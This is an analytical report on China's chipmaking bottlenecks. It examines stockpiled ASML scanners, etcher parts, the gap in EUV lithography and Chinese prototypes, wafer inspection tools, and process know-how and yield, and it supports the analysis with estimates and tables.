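By autumn 2026, China had an estimated 343 immersion DUV machines, including 270 ASML scanners that can make 7nm chips (Shilov, 2026, *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*). WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) links the estimate to a think tank, the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, and to the NXT:1980i. *Lithography War* (2026), by the pseudonymous lithography specialist @lithos_graphein, counts about 350 advanced scanners and says all of them are in operation. Benchmark.pl's *Chiny wykupiły maszyny na zapas. Mogą mieć ich setki* (2026), however, reports that buyers put some machines in warehouses.

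Scanners can't be the binding constraint for a fab that has spare ones in storage, but if all 350 are running at full capacity, one more might well raise output.

Purchase records give a rough idea of how many machines could be spare. The AI Futures Project counts about 180 DUV machines imported between 2021 and 2024. If McGuire was counting the same machines, China bought 90 in 2024 and 50 to 60 in 2023. If its fabs had still needed only 20 a year, as in 2021 and 2022, the purchases in 2023 and 2024 would have left 100 to 110 spare. That surplus would last five years at 20 a year, or three years if expansion required 35 a year. Gerke's *China hortet ASML-Technik* also reports that the hoarded machines should cover several years of expansion. The true surplus is probably smaller, because Chinese chipmakers were building new fabs in those years and must have used some of the extra machines.

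Chinese fabs are still buying ASML's machines. In 2024 they bought €8.92 billion of them, 41% of ASML's system sales. China's expected share of ASML's total revenue in 2026 is about 20%, but that is still around €9 billion because ASML's sales have grown so much. The 2026 figure also includes servicing, so machine sales to China have fallen somewhat, though much less than China's share. Fabs with plenty of scanners might keep buying because they expect a ban. By late November the Senate's defence bill included the MATCH Act, which would impose one.

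Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs are upgrading their older ASML scanners to make them faster, steadier and more accurate, which also suggests that scanner time is valuable. A fab with spare scanners in storage would have less reason to do this, unless the spares were no better or the fab was saving them for later.

National totals also don't show which companies own the scanners. SMIC's 7nm lines depend on foreign tools that it acquired before the controls, and the 270 capable scanners also have to serve memory makers and 28nm production. Another company's surplus doesn't help SMIC's advanced lines unless that company transfers scanners to SMIC, which the controls are meant to prevent. Huawei's network of nominally independent fabs may provide a way around that restriction. Scanners could therefore be the binding constraint for SMIC even if China as a whole has more than it needs,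 but there is little evidence of a severe shortage.

### Scanners against parts for etchers

As long as Chinese fabs can import complete tools, they don't need domestic scanners or domestic power supplies. If imports stop, which of the two is the tighter constraint depends on how long they stop for.

In a complete cut-off, a shortage of etcher parts would do damage sooner than a shortage of immersion scanners. Fabs regularly replace worn chamber parts, and a toolmaker's stock of power supplies may last only a year or two. China's surplus of scanners could last several years if fabs can keep them running without ASML. An etcher part could therefore be the binding constraint in the first year.

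Over ten years, the immersion scanner is likely to be a tighter constraint than parts for other tools. Chinese makers of etcher parts only have to match one component at a time, and fabs already use thousands of the tools those parts go into. Aishengna has to match a lens, a laser and two stages, then get them to work together all day, placing patterns within a few nanometres of their targets. Its first machines only reached fabs in 2025 and 2026, so a Chinese scanner fit for 7nm will probably arrive well after the etcher parts.

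Even with a finished domestic scanner, China would still depend on imported photoresist. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the resist that immersion scanners use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Resist is a consumable, not part of any tool, so China could build every machine on the line and still need Japanese resist to print a 7nm chip.

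## How much does the lack of EUV lithography hold China back?

A perfect copy of ASML's best immersion scanner would only give China the kind of machine that TSMC used for its first 7nm chips in 2018. Since then, the leading chipmakers have printed their finest layers with EUV, which China cannot buy and cannot yet build. Without it, China will find it very hard to make chips at 5nm and below at a competitive cost. The lack of EUV has a much smaller effect on how many 7nm-class chips China can make.

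### How an EUV scanner works

Lamps cannot produce the 13.5 nm light that EUV needs, and lasers cannot produce it directly, so ASML makes it by firing a laser at tin. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes a generator that shoots droplets of molten tin through a near vacuum, 60,000 a second in the latest commercial machines. A powerful carbon dioxide laser, called the drive laser, hits each droplet twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma that is about 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and gives off a burst of EUV light.

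A curved mirror called the collector catches part of this light and focuses it at the entrance to the scanner. The collector is the mirror closest to the plasma, so tin settles on it and dulls it. A flow of hydrogen helps keep it clean, but fabs must still replace it regularly, and more often at higher power. Wang Dong, writing for the Chinese news site TMTPost in November 2026, counts the collector among the largest running costs of an EUV machine.

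Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors, each made of more than 100 thin layers. Even these mirrors absorb more than 30% of the light at every reflection, according to *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (Shintake, 2024). In current machines, four mirrors shape the beam and direct it at the mask. The mask is also a mirror, with the chip's pattern laid over it in absorbing material. Six more mirrors shrink the reflected image and project it onto the wafer. The mask and wafer stages move as they do in an immersion scanner, but in a vacuum.

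### What EUV saves at 5nm and below

The resolution formula for immersion scanners also applies here. Today's standard EUV machines have a numerical aperture of 0.33, and Shintake uses a k₁ of 0.36 for EUV, which gives

half-pitch = 0.36 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 15 nm

The closest wires on a 5nm chip are about 30 nm apart, which an EUV scanner can print in one exposure. An immersion scanner can't print wires closer than about 80 nm apart in one exposure, so it needs multi-patterning.

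EUV saves money mainly on the steps around each exposure, not on scanners. If one EUV exposure replaces four immersion exposures, the fab avoids three rounds of coating, developing, etching, cleaning and measuring on that layer, and needs fewer tools for those steps. Scanner spending changes little. An EUV machine costs about $250 million and prints about 220 wafers an hour, while an immersion scanner costs about $90 million and prints 330. Each wafer per hour of capacity therefore costs $1.1 million with EUV and $0.27 million with immersion, so one EUV exposure requires about as much scanner capital as four immersion exposures.

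The gain in yield could be larger. If a chip has ten such layers and 99% of chips survive each exposure and the steps that follow it, 90% survive the ten exposures that EUV needs, but only 67% survive the forty that immersion needs. If each extra round takes a day, the wafer also spends another month in the fab, so engineers wait that much longer to learn whether a process change worked.

EUV also causes defects of its own. Shintake calculates that each EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a photon from an immersion scanner, so the same dose contains far fewer photons. At 30 millijoules per square centimetre, a typical dose, only about 20 photons land on each square nanometre. Random variation in where they land makes edges rough and can leave a contact hole closed. According to Shintake, large-scale production can tolerate fewer than 3 failures per 100 billion contacts. A fab can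 reduce this randomness with a higher dose, but each exposure then takes longer unless the light source is stronger.

### China's prototypes

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) described a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers had finished it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. It filled almost an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's most advanced machine is about the size of a school bus. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

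Much of the prototype seems to depend on foreign parts. Reuters' sources said the project salvages components from older ASML machines, buys parts from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, and uses export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. They said the prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because optics like those from Zeiss are hard to obtain. A state institute in Changchun got the light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still needed a lot of work.

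In *China's EUV "breakthrough"?*, the trade journalist van Gerven (2025) wrote that hundreds of laboratories could generate EUV light if they tried, and that Reuters had reported nothing about other crucial parts of a scanner, such as the wafer stages. Reuters also did not give the power of the light source. His criticism seems fair as an objection to the word "prototype", but a state project with thousands of engineers, experienced ASML staff and real ASML parts is a more serious effort than a laboratory experiment.

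Some earlier reports about Chinese EUV machines were too optimistic. In March 2025 TrendForce relayed a rumour that trial production would begin late that year and manufacturing in 2026. But in October 2026 Richard Yu, who chairs Huawei's consumer business, still described EUV equipment as under development. He told journalists that Chinese chipmakers still relied on DUV, according to *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026). WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) noted that there was no timetable yet.

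Chinese researchers are trying several kinds of EUV light source. A group in Harbin makes its plasma with an electrical discharge. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* compares this to Western technology from 15 years ago and puts its power at a twentieth of the Western level. The only EUV scanner ever delivered with a discharge source went to the Belgian research centre imec in 2011. In Shanghai, a team under Lin Nan, once ASML's head of light source technology, fires a solid-state laser at tin. The team converted 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, which Zhang (2025) reports is more than half the efficiency of commercial systems.

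The Chinese EUV light source with the most detailed public specifications comes from Langdao Silex, a start-up with roots in a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University. The company showed a prototype at a Shanghai trade fair in October 2026. Staff at its stand said that 90% of the system was domestic and that mass production was three to five years away, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*. That timeline covers only the light source, not a whole scanner.

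| | Langdao's source, 2026 | ASML's sources |
|---|---|---|
| EUV output | Over 15 W | 250 W in 2018, about 600 W in 2026 |
| Drive laser | 1,000 W | Up to 40,000 W |
| Reliability | Over 100 hours of continuous running | Machines available about 90% of the time in 2018 |

Langdao's product page does not state where the company measured the 15 W, which matters because the collector loses much of the light. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) gives the source's conversion efficiency as above 2%. At exactly 2%, a 1,000 W laser would produce 20 W of EUV light. A collector with 70% reflectivity could pass on at most 14 W, even if it caught all the light. Both specifications are minimums, so the calculation is not proof, but Langdao may well have measured the 15 W before the collector, in which case a scanner would receive less.

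### How many wafers could 15 watts print?

A wafer 300 mm across has an area of about 707 square centimetres. At 30 millijoules per square centimetre, it needs about 21 joules of EUV light. The time for each wafer is then

seconds per wafer = handling time + 21 J / (source power × share of light that reaches the wafer)

That share depends mostly on the mirrors. Shintake assumes each one reflects 65% of the light, so ten mirrors leave 0.65¹⁰, or 1.3%. The mask removes about a third of what remains, leaving a little under 1%. The design study *High-NA In-Line Projector for EUV Lithography* (2025) assumes a higher reflectivity of about 70% and gets 1.4% after twelve reflections. So 1% is a reasonable round number. Suppose also that the machine spends 15 seconds per wafer on loading, alignment and moving between fields.

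| Source | Power | Exposure time | Wafers an hour, calculated | Wafers an hour, ASML's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langdao, 2026 | 15 W | 141 s | 23 | |
| ASML, 2018 | 250 W | 8.5 s | 153 | 125 |
| ASML, 2026 | 600 W | 3.5 s | 194 | About 220 |
| ASML, planned for 2030 | 1,000 W | 2.1 s | 210 | 330 |

The calculation somewhat overestimates the throughput of ASML's 2018 machine and underestimates that of its newer machines. At 330 wafers an hour, each wafer gets only 11 seconds in total, so ASML must expect to cut the handling time well below 15 seconds. Handling hardly matters at 15 W, because exposure takes 90% of the time.

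A 15 W source would probably print fewer than 23 wafers an hour, because the 1% figure counts only the light lost at the mirrors, and a real scanner loses light elsewhere too. By a rule of thumb reproduced on longform.social and based on data from Bernstein, each watt adds about 0.33 wafers an hour at the same dose, so a 15 W source would print only about five.

A fab with plenty of immersion scanners would have little use for such a machine. An immersion scanner that prints 330 wafers an hour can finish about 82 an hour if the layer needs four exposures. On the assumptions above, an EUV scanner would need a source of roughly 75 W to match that. A scanner with a weaker source might still be worth using for research, or for its better yield, but it would not free many immersion scanners for other work.

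Langdao's light source therefore shows that a localization rate can be a poor guide to performance. Langdao estimates that the source is 90% domestic, but its power is perhaps a sixteenth of what ASML's customers had when they began volume production. Wang Dong quotes Chinese brokers' estimates that the light source accounts for 15–20% of a lithography machine's value, so Langdao's domestic parts would make up at most 18% of the value of a complete scanner. In *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, Li (2026) identifies output power and long-term stability as the main remaining engineering problems.

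A weak EUV source may be good enough for uses other than printing chips. Japan's Gigaphoton makes EUV sources for inspecting and measuring masks, and Langdao sells its product as a low-power source.

### Could a few parts supply the missing power?

Subcomponents could still explain the low power if the parts that limit it are in the missing 10%. Wang Dong divides an EUV source into five subsystems: the drive laser, the droplet generator, the collector, the vacuum system and the control software. Germany's Trumpf is the only company that makes the drive laser for ASML. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the droplet generator, and Zeiss makes the collector. Langdao's laser has only 1,000 W. If output rose in proportion to laser power, 17,000 W would be enough for 250 W of EUV light, so a better laser alone might turn a demonstration into a useful source.

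This reply has some merit, at least if "subcomponent" is read broadly, but little support if the word is read narrowly. EUV machines share some parts with etchers, such as vacuum pumps, but Wang Dong lists Chinese suppliers for the vacuum system, and the difficult parts are specific to EUV. Trumpf's laser is also hard to call a part, since it weighs more than 17 tonnes and contains hundreds of thousands of components.

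ASML's experience also suggests that a stronger laser would not be enough. Its engineers had to discover that flattening the droplet first increases output, and they had to stop the plasma from sending light back into the laser. To reach 1,000 W in 2025, they strengthened the laser and raised the droplet rate from 60,000 to 100,000 a second. With a more powerful laser, Langdao would also have to solve these problems and deal with more heat and more tin on the collector.

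Optics are a better candidate for a missing part. If China could freely buy Zeiss's EUV mirrors, that would remove what people in the Shenzhen project consider its largest handicap. EUV therefore supports the broad reading better than immersion lithography does. In immersion, Chinese engineers reportedly already have Zeiss lenses and still cannot match ASML. But even with Zeiss's mirrors, the EUV project would need a stronger and more reliable light source, accurate stages that work in a vacuum, and years of testing.

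China could also try to build a scanner that needs a less powerful light source. Shintake proposes a machine with two projection mirrors instead of six and a simpler illuminator, and calculates that a 20 W source could then print 100 wafers an hour. Proportionally, a 15 W source would print 75. The machine would have a half-pitch of 24 nm, which is coarser than ASML's but much finer than an immersion scanner's 40 nm. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (O, 2026) proposes a different two-mirror design that would keep 50–60% of the light leaving the mask in each beam it accepts. Neither paper reports a working machine, and Shintake's design has other problems, including holes in the middle of the mirrors that block part of the image. Using fewer mirrors would ease China's shortage of source power, but each mirror would still have to be extremely precise.

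### What ASML's history does and does not predict

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001. Its first prototype lithography system, released in 2010, had a 1 W source, enough for customers to expose a few wafers very slowly. Source power reached 250 W in 2018, and the first phone with an EUV chip went on sale in 2019. ASML says high-volume manufacturing began at the start of 2020. The company spent more than €6 billion on research and development over 17 years.

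The industry had hoped to introduce EUV around 2010. The light source was by far the main reason for the delay, as van Gerven recounts in *ASML’s road to 1000-watt EUV source power*. The other parts were also difficult. TrendForce (2025) estimates that the optics, the mask and the vacuum environment, like the source, each took around ten years of research and gradual improvement.

IAPS overstates the difficulty when it writes that China will have to match the 17 years and €6 billion ASML spent on EUV. ASML did not know which kind of light source would work, or whether any would be powerful enough, and China knows the answer to both. ASML spent part of that time on a single problem whose solution is now fairly well known. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that a Chinese EUV machine was "no doubt" technically feasible and only a question of time.

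Other delays are harder to avoid. Zeiss needs months to make a mirror, and engineers can only learn how long a collector lasts by running it. China also has to develop many of its suppliers at the same time as the scanner, whereas ASML could buy the best laser, optics and vacuum equipment from several countries.

ASML's timeline also gives no clear date for China, because nobody outside the Shenzhen project knows which stage of ASML's programme the prototype matches. ASML took 18 years to get from its 2001 prototype to commercial chips, but only nine from its 2010 system. At the same pace from early 2025, China would reach commercial chips in 2043 if its prototype matches ASML's 2001 prototype, or in 2034 if it matches the 2010 system. TrendForce reports that UBS analysts think China is unlikely to develop EUV tools within a decade. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains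 wide* (Jo, 2026) reports similar doubts from interviews with Korean experts.

A machine that prints a few "working chips" in 2028 or 2030 would be comparable to ASML's early systems, which were years away from profitable use. A 15 W source might be enough to meet the government's target if the optics were good, but a fab would also need the machine to run day and night, with a low defect rate and at a reasonable cost per wafer.

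### The best chips and the number of chips

Both TSMC and SMIC reached 7nm without EUV, so China does not need it to make more 7nm-class AI processors. EUV scanners would still help if China could buy them. One that prints 220 wafers an hour and replaces four immersion exposures with one does the work of nearly three immersion scanners. But freeing those immersion scanners would increase output only if scanner time were scarce, and China's large stock of ASML machines makes that doubtful for the country as a whole. For 7nm chips, the lack of EUV mainly raises costs and causes more defects, which lower yield.

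The extra exposures become much more expensive at 5nm, and the difficulty keeps growing at smaller nodes. A fab might still make such chips with immersion scanners if its government covered the cost of low yields, but it would struggle to compete with TSMC on price or volume. EUV scanners are also improving. ASML shipped its first scanner with an aperture of 0.55 in 2023, and by the formula above, it can print a half-pitch of about 9 nm.

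Without EUV, China may also need more chips to get the same computing power. If one processor made with EUV does the work of two made without it, China would need twice as many processors, along with more wafers, packaging and electricity. If the best foreign processor later does the work of four, China would need four times as many. The lack of EUV would then hold China back more each year, even if its own production lines kept improving.

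Huawei is trying to narrow this gap through design. Its "LogicFolding" method shortens the wires inside a chip so signals take less time to cross it, and the company also speeds up the connections between chips. Yu presented these methods as ways to compensate for China's lack of the best manufacturing technology, but still called EUV machines essential for advanced chips.

How much the lack of EUV holds China back therefore depends on its goal. If China wants to match the per-chip performance of the best foreign processors at a similar cost, EUV is probably the hardest input to replace, and no supply of valves or RF generators would make up for its absence. If China wants to make as many 7nm-class processors as possible in 2027 and 2028, a domestic EUV scanner will almost certainly come too late to help.

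## Could measuring and inspecting wafers be the constraint?

A fab that makes 7nm chips without EUV needs extra exposures and has to check the result of each one. Many of the best tools for this come from KLA, an American company that can no longer sell to China's most advanced fabs or service the machines it already sold them. That makes inspection a serious candidate for the binding constraint, although Chinese toolmakers are further along in this area than in lithography. Their largest remaining gaps are in finding unexpected defects on patterned wafers and on photomasks.

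### How a fab finds a defect

The search for defects usually starts with an optical inspector, which photographs the wafer and compares each chip with its neighbours. The chips should be identical, so any difference may be a defect. A bright-field inspector forms its image from reflected light. A dark-field inspector collects only scattered light, which makes it faster and good at spotting particles but worse at finding subtle faults in the pattern. Fabs also run blank wafers through an etcher or deposition tool, then count the particles on them to check whether the tool is dirty.

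Light can't form a sharp image of a 20 nm defect because its wavelength is about ten times as long. The inspector looks for a slight change in brightness instead. For a particle much smaller than the wavelength,

scattered light ∝ d⁶ / λ⁴

where d is the particle's diameter and λ the wavelength. A particle half as wide scatters only 1/64 as much light. Shortening the wavelength from 266 nm to 193 nm recovers a factor of 3.6, so smaller defects quickly become much harder to find.

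An electron beam can resolve details of a few nanometres. It can also reveal some broken connections below the surface, because metal that is cut off from the rest of the circuit charges differently. But optical inspection is more than 1,000 times as fast, according to Skyverse's *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), the annual report summary of a leading Chinese inspection company. If an optical tool needed an hour to inspect a whole wafer, an electron beam would need about six weeks. Fabs therefore use electron beams on small areas and for review, which means examining the places an optical tool has flagged.

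Metrology tools measure features that are supposed to be on the wafer. They work out a film's thickness from how it reflects light. To measure line width, a fab can use an electron microscope, or shine light on a repeating pattern and calculate which line shape would produce that reflection. Overlay tools compare marks printed in different layers and send the alignment error to the scanner, which corrects for it on the next wafers. Mask inspection catches flaws that are particularly expensive because the scanner copies them onto every field it prints.

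Without these tools, the fab learns of most defects only from the final electrical test. By then the wafer has been through hundreds of steps over several months, and the test may not show which step did the damage. Engineers also need the tools to find and fix faults that are tiny at each step but add up over the whole process. By Skyverse's calculation, a 500-step process yields about 95% if 99.99% of chips survive each step, and 90% if 99.98% do. With 500 chips per wafer, each step ruins one chip every 20 wafers in the first case and one every ten in the second.

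Multi-patterning means a fab has to measure more alignments. A layer printed with one mask only has to line up with the layer below. When a layer is split between n masks, each mask has to line up with the layer below and with the other masks, which makes n + n(n−1)/2 alignments. Four masks therefore give ten possible alignment errors instead of one, though a fab doesn't measure all of them. Skyverse reports that a 28nm process takes several hundred steps, while one at 14nm or below takes nearly a thousand because of multi-patterning.

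### KLA's position

24/7 Wall St.'s *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs* (2026) puts KLA's share of the metrology and inspection market at 73.8% in 2025, up from 72.6% a year earlier. It attributes KLA's recent results to more checks on each wafer rather than more wafers. The Henry Fund (2026), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, puts the share at about 60%. The two sources probably define the market differently, but by either figure KLA sells more than all its competitors combined.

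Yole Group (2026) names Applied Materials and Japan's Lasertec, which specializes in mask inspection, as the other market leaders. Hitachi High-Tech of Japan and ASML also make electron-beam tools. A Chinese fab that loses its American suppliers therefore still has suppliers in US-allied countries for some kinds of inspection. It has fewer good options for bright-field inspection, where KLA is strongest and Applied, another supplier, is also American.

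Measurement and inspection tools account for a fairly small share of what fabs spend on equipment. The Henry Fund puts the share at 7.4%, which KLA's management expects to reach 9% by 2030, while the Chinese toolmaker Wuhan Jingce puts it at about 13%.

### What Chinese companies sell

Skyverse makes mainly optical tools. Wuhan Jingce's range includes electron-beam tools, and the company also makes equipment for testing displays. Its customers include SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. The table below combines figures from the market researcher VLSI, as quoted by Skyverse, with the progress reported in Wuhan Jingce's *2026年半年度报告* (2026), Skyverse's *2025年半年度报告* (2025) and Skyverse's annual report.

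| Type of tool | Share of world sales, 2024 | Chinese progress |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-field inspection | 19.4% | Jingce: accepted at 28nm, delivered at 14nm |
| Mask inspection | 12.6% | Neither company lists a product |
| Blank-wafer inspection | 10.0% | Skyverse: over 300 delivered by mid-2025 |
| Electron-beam inspection and review | 9.7% | Jingce: accepted at 7nm, mainly for review |
| Optical line-width measurement | 9.1% | Jingce: some models accepted at 7nm |
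| Dark-field inspection of patterned wafers | 7.3% | Skyverse: on trial in mid-2025, adding to revenue by year-end |
| Overlay measurement | 6.3% | Skyverse: selling in volume |
| Electron-beam line-width measurement | 6.1% | Jingce: delivered for a node between 10nm and 19nm |
| Film-thickness measurement | 3.7% | Jingce: some models accepted at 7nm |

The types of tool that Jingce has had accepted at 7nm make up about 22% of world sales. Bright-field and mask inspection make up 32%, and neither company reports an accepted tool of either type below 28nm. "Accepted" means that a customer agreed the machine met its specification, but the fab may not trust it with the hardest layers. Jingce does not give the number of machines.

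Chinese makers' sales are still small. Skyverse had revenue of 2.05 billion yuan in 2025. Jingce's semiconductor business took in about 560 million yuan in the first half of that year, so perhaps 1.1 billion over the whole year. Together that is around $440 million, or roughly 8–10% of the Chinese market, which Yole estimates at $4.45 billion (quoted by Skyverse) and QYResearch at $5.58 billion (quoted by Jingce). Smaller Chinese makers would add to that share.

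Chinese makers of tools for measuring and inspecting wafers have between 2% and 3% of the world market. According to Dohmen and Feldgoise's figures, Chinese makers of etchers have a much larger share of their market, about a tenth, while Chinese makers of scanners have a far smaller share of theirs.

These figures contradict McGuire, who testified in November 2025 that five American and allied companies had a 100% market share "in all metrology and inspection tools". His five do not include Lasertec or any Chinese company, though Skyverse had delivered hundreds of inspection tools by then. As of August 2026, the narrower claim that allied companies hold the whole market for *advanced* tools also looks wrong, because customers have accepted Jingce's tools at 7nm. Allied companies may still hold the whole 7nm market for bright-field inspection, the largest single category and the one that would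 be hardest to do without.

### Is it a problem of parts or of data?

A bright-field inspector needs a very bright source of short-wavelength light, because small defects scatter very little light. KLA's best machines use a plasma that a laser keeps hot. They also need lenses that work over a range of ultraviolet wavelengths, sensors that pick up faint signals at high speed, and a stage that moves the wafer smoothly enough to keep the image sharp. If each pixel covers 50 by 50 nm, a 300 mm wafer has about 28 trillion pixels, so scanning it in an hour means processing nearly 8 billion pixels a second.

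The software then has to distinguish defects from harmless variations in line width or film thickness, which also change the brightness. If it wrongly flagged one pixel in a billion, it would report 28,000 false defects on each wafer, far more than a review tool could check in a reasonable time. Making the software less sensitive removes false alarms but also makes it miss real defects.

To tune this balance, engineers need images of many kinds of defect, electron-beam pictures that identify each one, and test results that show whether the chip failed. Only a fab running the process can supply all three. KLA has worked with the leading chipmakers for decades, and although the defect data belongs to its customers, its engineers have learned which signals to look for at each new node. Chinese companies have only a few 7nm production lines to learn from. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment*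 (2026) calls the lack of a deep feedback loop with fabs the critical barrier at advanced nodes for Chinese toolmakers in general.

But the data barrier is lower than this suggests. Skyverse sells software that automatically sorts defects using data from every defect-inspection machine on a customer's line, and its overlay software can combine readings from several brands of machine. A fab with imported KLA tools could use their results to train Chinese software and check Chinese machines. The joint development projects that CSET describes should also give Chinese toolmakers more access to this data.

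Parts matter for inspection tools too. Skyverse warned investors in 2025 that trade friction could lead suppliers of some core parts to cut back or stop deliveries. A year later, Jingce wrote that its bright-field inspector had become more mature and that the tool's supply of core parts had improved and stabilised. Neither company identified the parts, but they are unlikely to include RF generators or etching-gas valves, because an optical inspector has no plasma chamber. Inspection therefore gives little support to the narrow reading of the subcomponent thesis.

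The pattern of Chinese progress doesn't show whether components or software are the constraint. Most of the tools accepted at 7nm measure a structure that engineers already know is there, or look closely at a place another tool has flagged. Bright-field inspection searches a whole wafer for unknown defects, which demands more of the light source, the sensors and the software, so a lag there is consistent with either explanation.

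If Jingce could freely buy KLA's light sources and sensors, its machines would probably detect smaller defects soon afterwards. Software can't find a defect if the sensor never picked up its signal. But Jingce would still need months or years of inspecting 7nm wafers to learn which signals to ignore. Parts probably limit what a Chinese bright-field inspector can detect today, while data and software determine how long it takes to become useful in production. Of the two, data will probably be slower to acquire, because it accumulates only as fast as fabs run advanced wafers and share the results.

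### How far can imported and slower tools go?

Chinese fabs already own many foreign inspection tools. China's market for inspection tools grew by an average of 19.5% a year between 2020 and 2025, according to Yole Group. If growth was steady, fabs spent about $18 billion in those six years, most of it on imports. The imported machines keep working after a ban, although their lamps, lasers and detectors wear out. But the $18 billion also covers memory makers and older fabs, and Yole links the growth in spending to 3D NAND, packaging and HBM, so the total is weak evidence of how many tools SMIC has for 7nm.

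McGuire's own testimony contains better evidence against an inspection constraint. He said that SMIC South, which runs China's largest 7nm line, had lost access to all US technology but had still expanded and improved its yields, with help from US allies' tools and maintenance. If new KLA machines and KLA's engineers had been indispensable, SMIC South should not have been able to do either. It might have improved faster with them, though, and it may have been using tools bought before the cut-off.

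A fab can also make do with fewer or less sensitive inspectors, up to a point. Wafers travel in lots of 25, and a fab usually inspects only some of them. Suppose an etcher starts causing defects just after an inspection. If the fab inspects one lot in every k, and each inspection catches the fault with probability p, the average number of lots processed before anyone notices is

lots at risk = k / p

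| Inspection | k | p | Wafers at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, one lot in four | 4 | 0.9 | 111 |
| Good tool, one lot in eight | 8 | 0.9 | 222 |
| Poor tool, one lot in four | 4 | 0.3 | 333 |
| Poor tool, every lot | 1 | 0.3 | 83 |

Halving the number of inspections doubles the loss, which is expensive but doesn't stop production. A poor tool can do better than a good one if the fab can inspect four times as many lots with it. But if the tool can't detect the defect at all, p is zero and extra inspections don't help. The fab then has to find the cause by slower methods, such as scanning small areas with an electron beam, or cutting failed chips open with an ion beam and looking at them under a microscope. If the fab suspects a mask, it can print a test wafer and look for a flaw that repeats in every field.

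Some signs suggest that Chinese fabs want more inspection tools than they can get. Jingce's backlog of semiconductor orders had nearly doubled to 3.6 billion yuan by August 2026, or 2.8 years of sales at its first-half rate, while its semiconductor revenue had grown by only 15%. More than 70% of its new semiconductor orders were for nodes below 28nm. Jingce's growing backlog looks more like a sign of scarcity than the falling orders at the power-supply maker Hengyunchang. But fabs may be ordering Chinese tools because of political pressure or fear of a wider ban, and the backlog may be large partly because customers take a long time to accept new machines. Skyverse also postponed completion of a production project to June 2027 (Skyverse, 2026). It would have had less reason to do so if a lack of factory space had been limiting its sales.

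A shortage of good inspection tools is therefore more likely to slow the rise in SMIC's 7nm yields than to limit how many lines it can equip. If all imports stopped, lithography would still be the tighter constraint on a new 28nm line, because a customer has accepted Jingce's bright-field inspector at that node while Chinese immersion scanners are still on trial. At 7nm, China has neither a proven scanner nor an accepted bright-field inspector of its own. Jingce still has to win acceptance at 14nm and then at 7nm, which could easily take until 2030. Most forecasts put a Chinese scanner capable of 7nm work somewhat later than that.

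## How much depends on process know-how and learning to raise yield?

A fab can own every tool it needs and still produce mostly faulty chips. SMIC makes its best processors on immersion scanners, the same type of tool TSMC used to make its first 7nm chips profitably in 2018, but SMIC's yields on large AI chips appear to be much worse. Some of the gap comes from tools and servicing that SMIC can't buy, but a good part probably comes from having less experience. SMIC is gaining that experience, although each switch to an unproven Chinese tool slows its learning a little.

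### Why the recipe does not come with the tool

A recipe is the list of settings for one step on one tool, such as gas flow, pressure, power, temperature and time. Toolmakers supply starting recipes that work on test wafers. The fab then has to adapt hundreds of them to its own films and patterns, and decide the order of the steps. This work, called process integration, is difficult because the best setting for one step depends on the steps before and after it.

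The wires in a chip, which a fab makes by etching trenches and filling them with copper, are a good example. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, examined cross-sections of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip, which SMIC makes, and found that the finest trenches narrow more towards the bottom than those in the layers above. A slight taper helps copper fill the trench without leaving gaps, but too much leaves a thin wire with high resistance. The right shape therefore depends on the deposition tool as well as the etcher, and engineers who change one recipe may have to change the other.

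Similarly, a transistor's fins, which are thin ridges of silicon, control the current better when they are tall and narrow but also break more easily. If fins start collapsing during cleaning, engineers can make them shorter, change the liquid or dry the wafer differently, but any of these changes may cause a new problem later in the process.

A process step with ten settings and three possible values for each has 59,049 combinations, too many to test them all. Experienced engineers know which few are worth testing, partly because they remember what failed. This is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. Taking a rival's chip apart shows the finished structure, but not the settings that produced it. SMIC's second 7nm process, N+2, is supposedly a close copy of TSMC's N7, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*.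 SMIC would still have had to work out most of the settings itself.

A chipmaker can buy some know-how, if its suppliers and their governments allow it. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) attributes the rapid progress of the memory maker CXMT partly to engineers it hired from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. It also says that the toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron taught CXMT parts of the process.

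### Why large chips suffer most

The simplest model of yield assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random. If there are D defects per square centimetre on average, a chip with an area of A square centimetres has A × D of them on average. The chance that it has none is

yield = e^(−A × D)

This is the Poisson model, and the table applies it to three chip sizes. A phone processor is about 1.4 cm², and each of the two processor dies in Huawei's Ascend 950 is about 4 cm². The dies in its predecessor, the Ascend 910C, are slightly larger than 6.5 cm².

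| Defects per cm² | Yield at 1.4 cm² | Yield at 4 cm² | Yield at 6.5 cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 67% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 45% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 30% | 14% |

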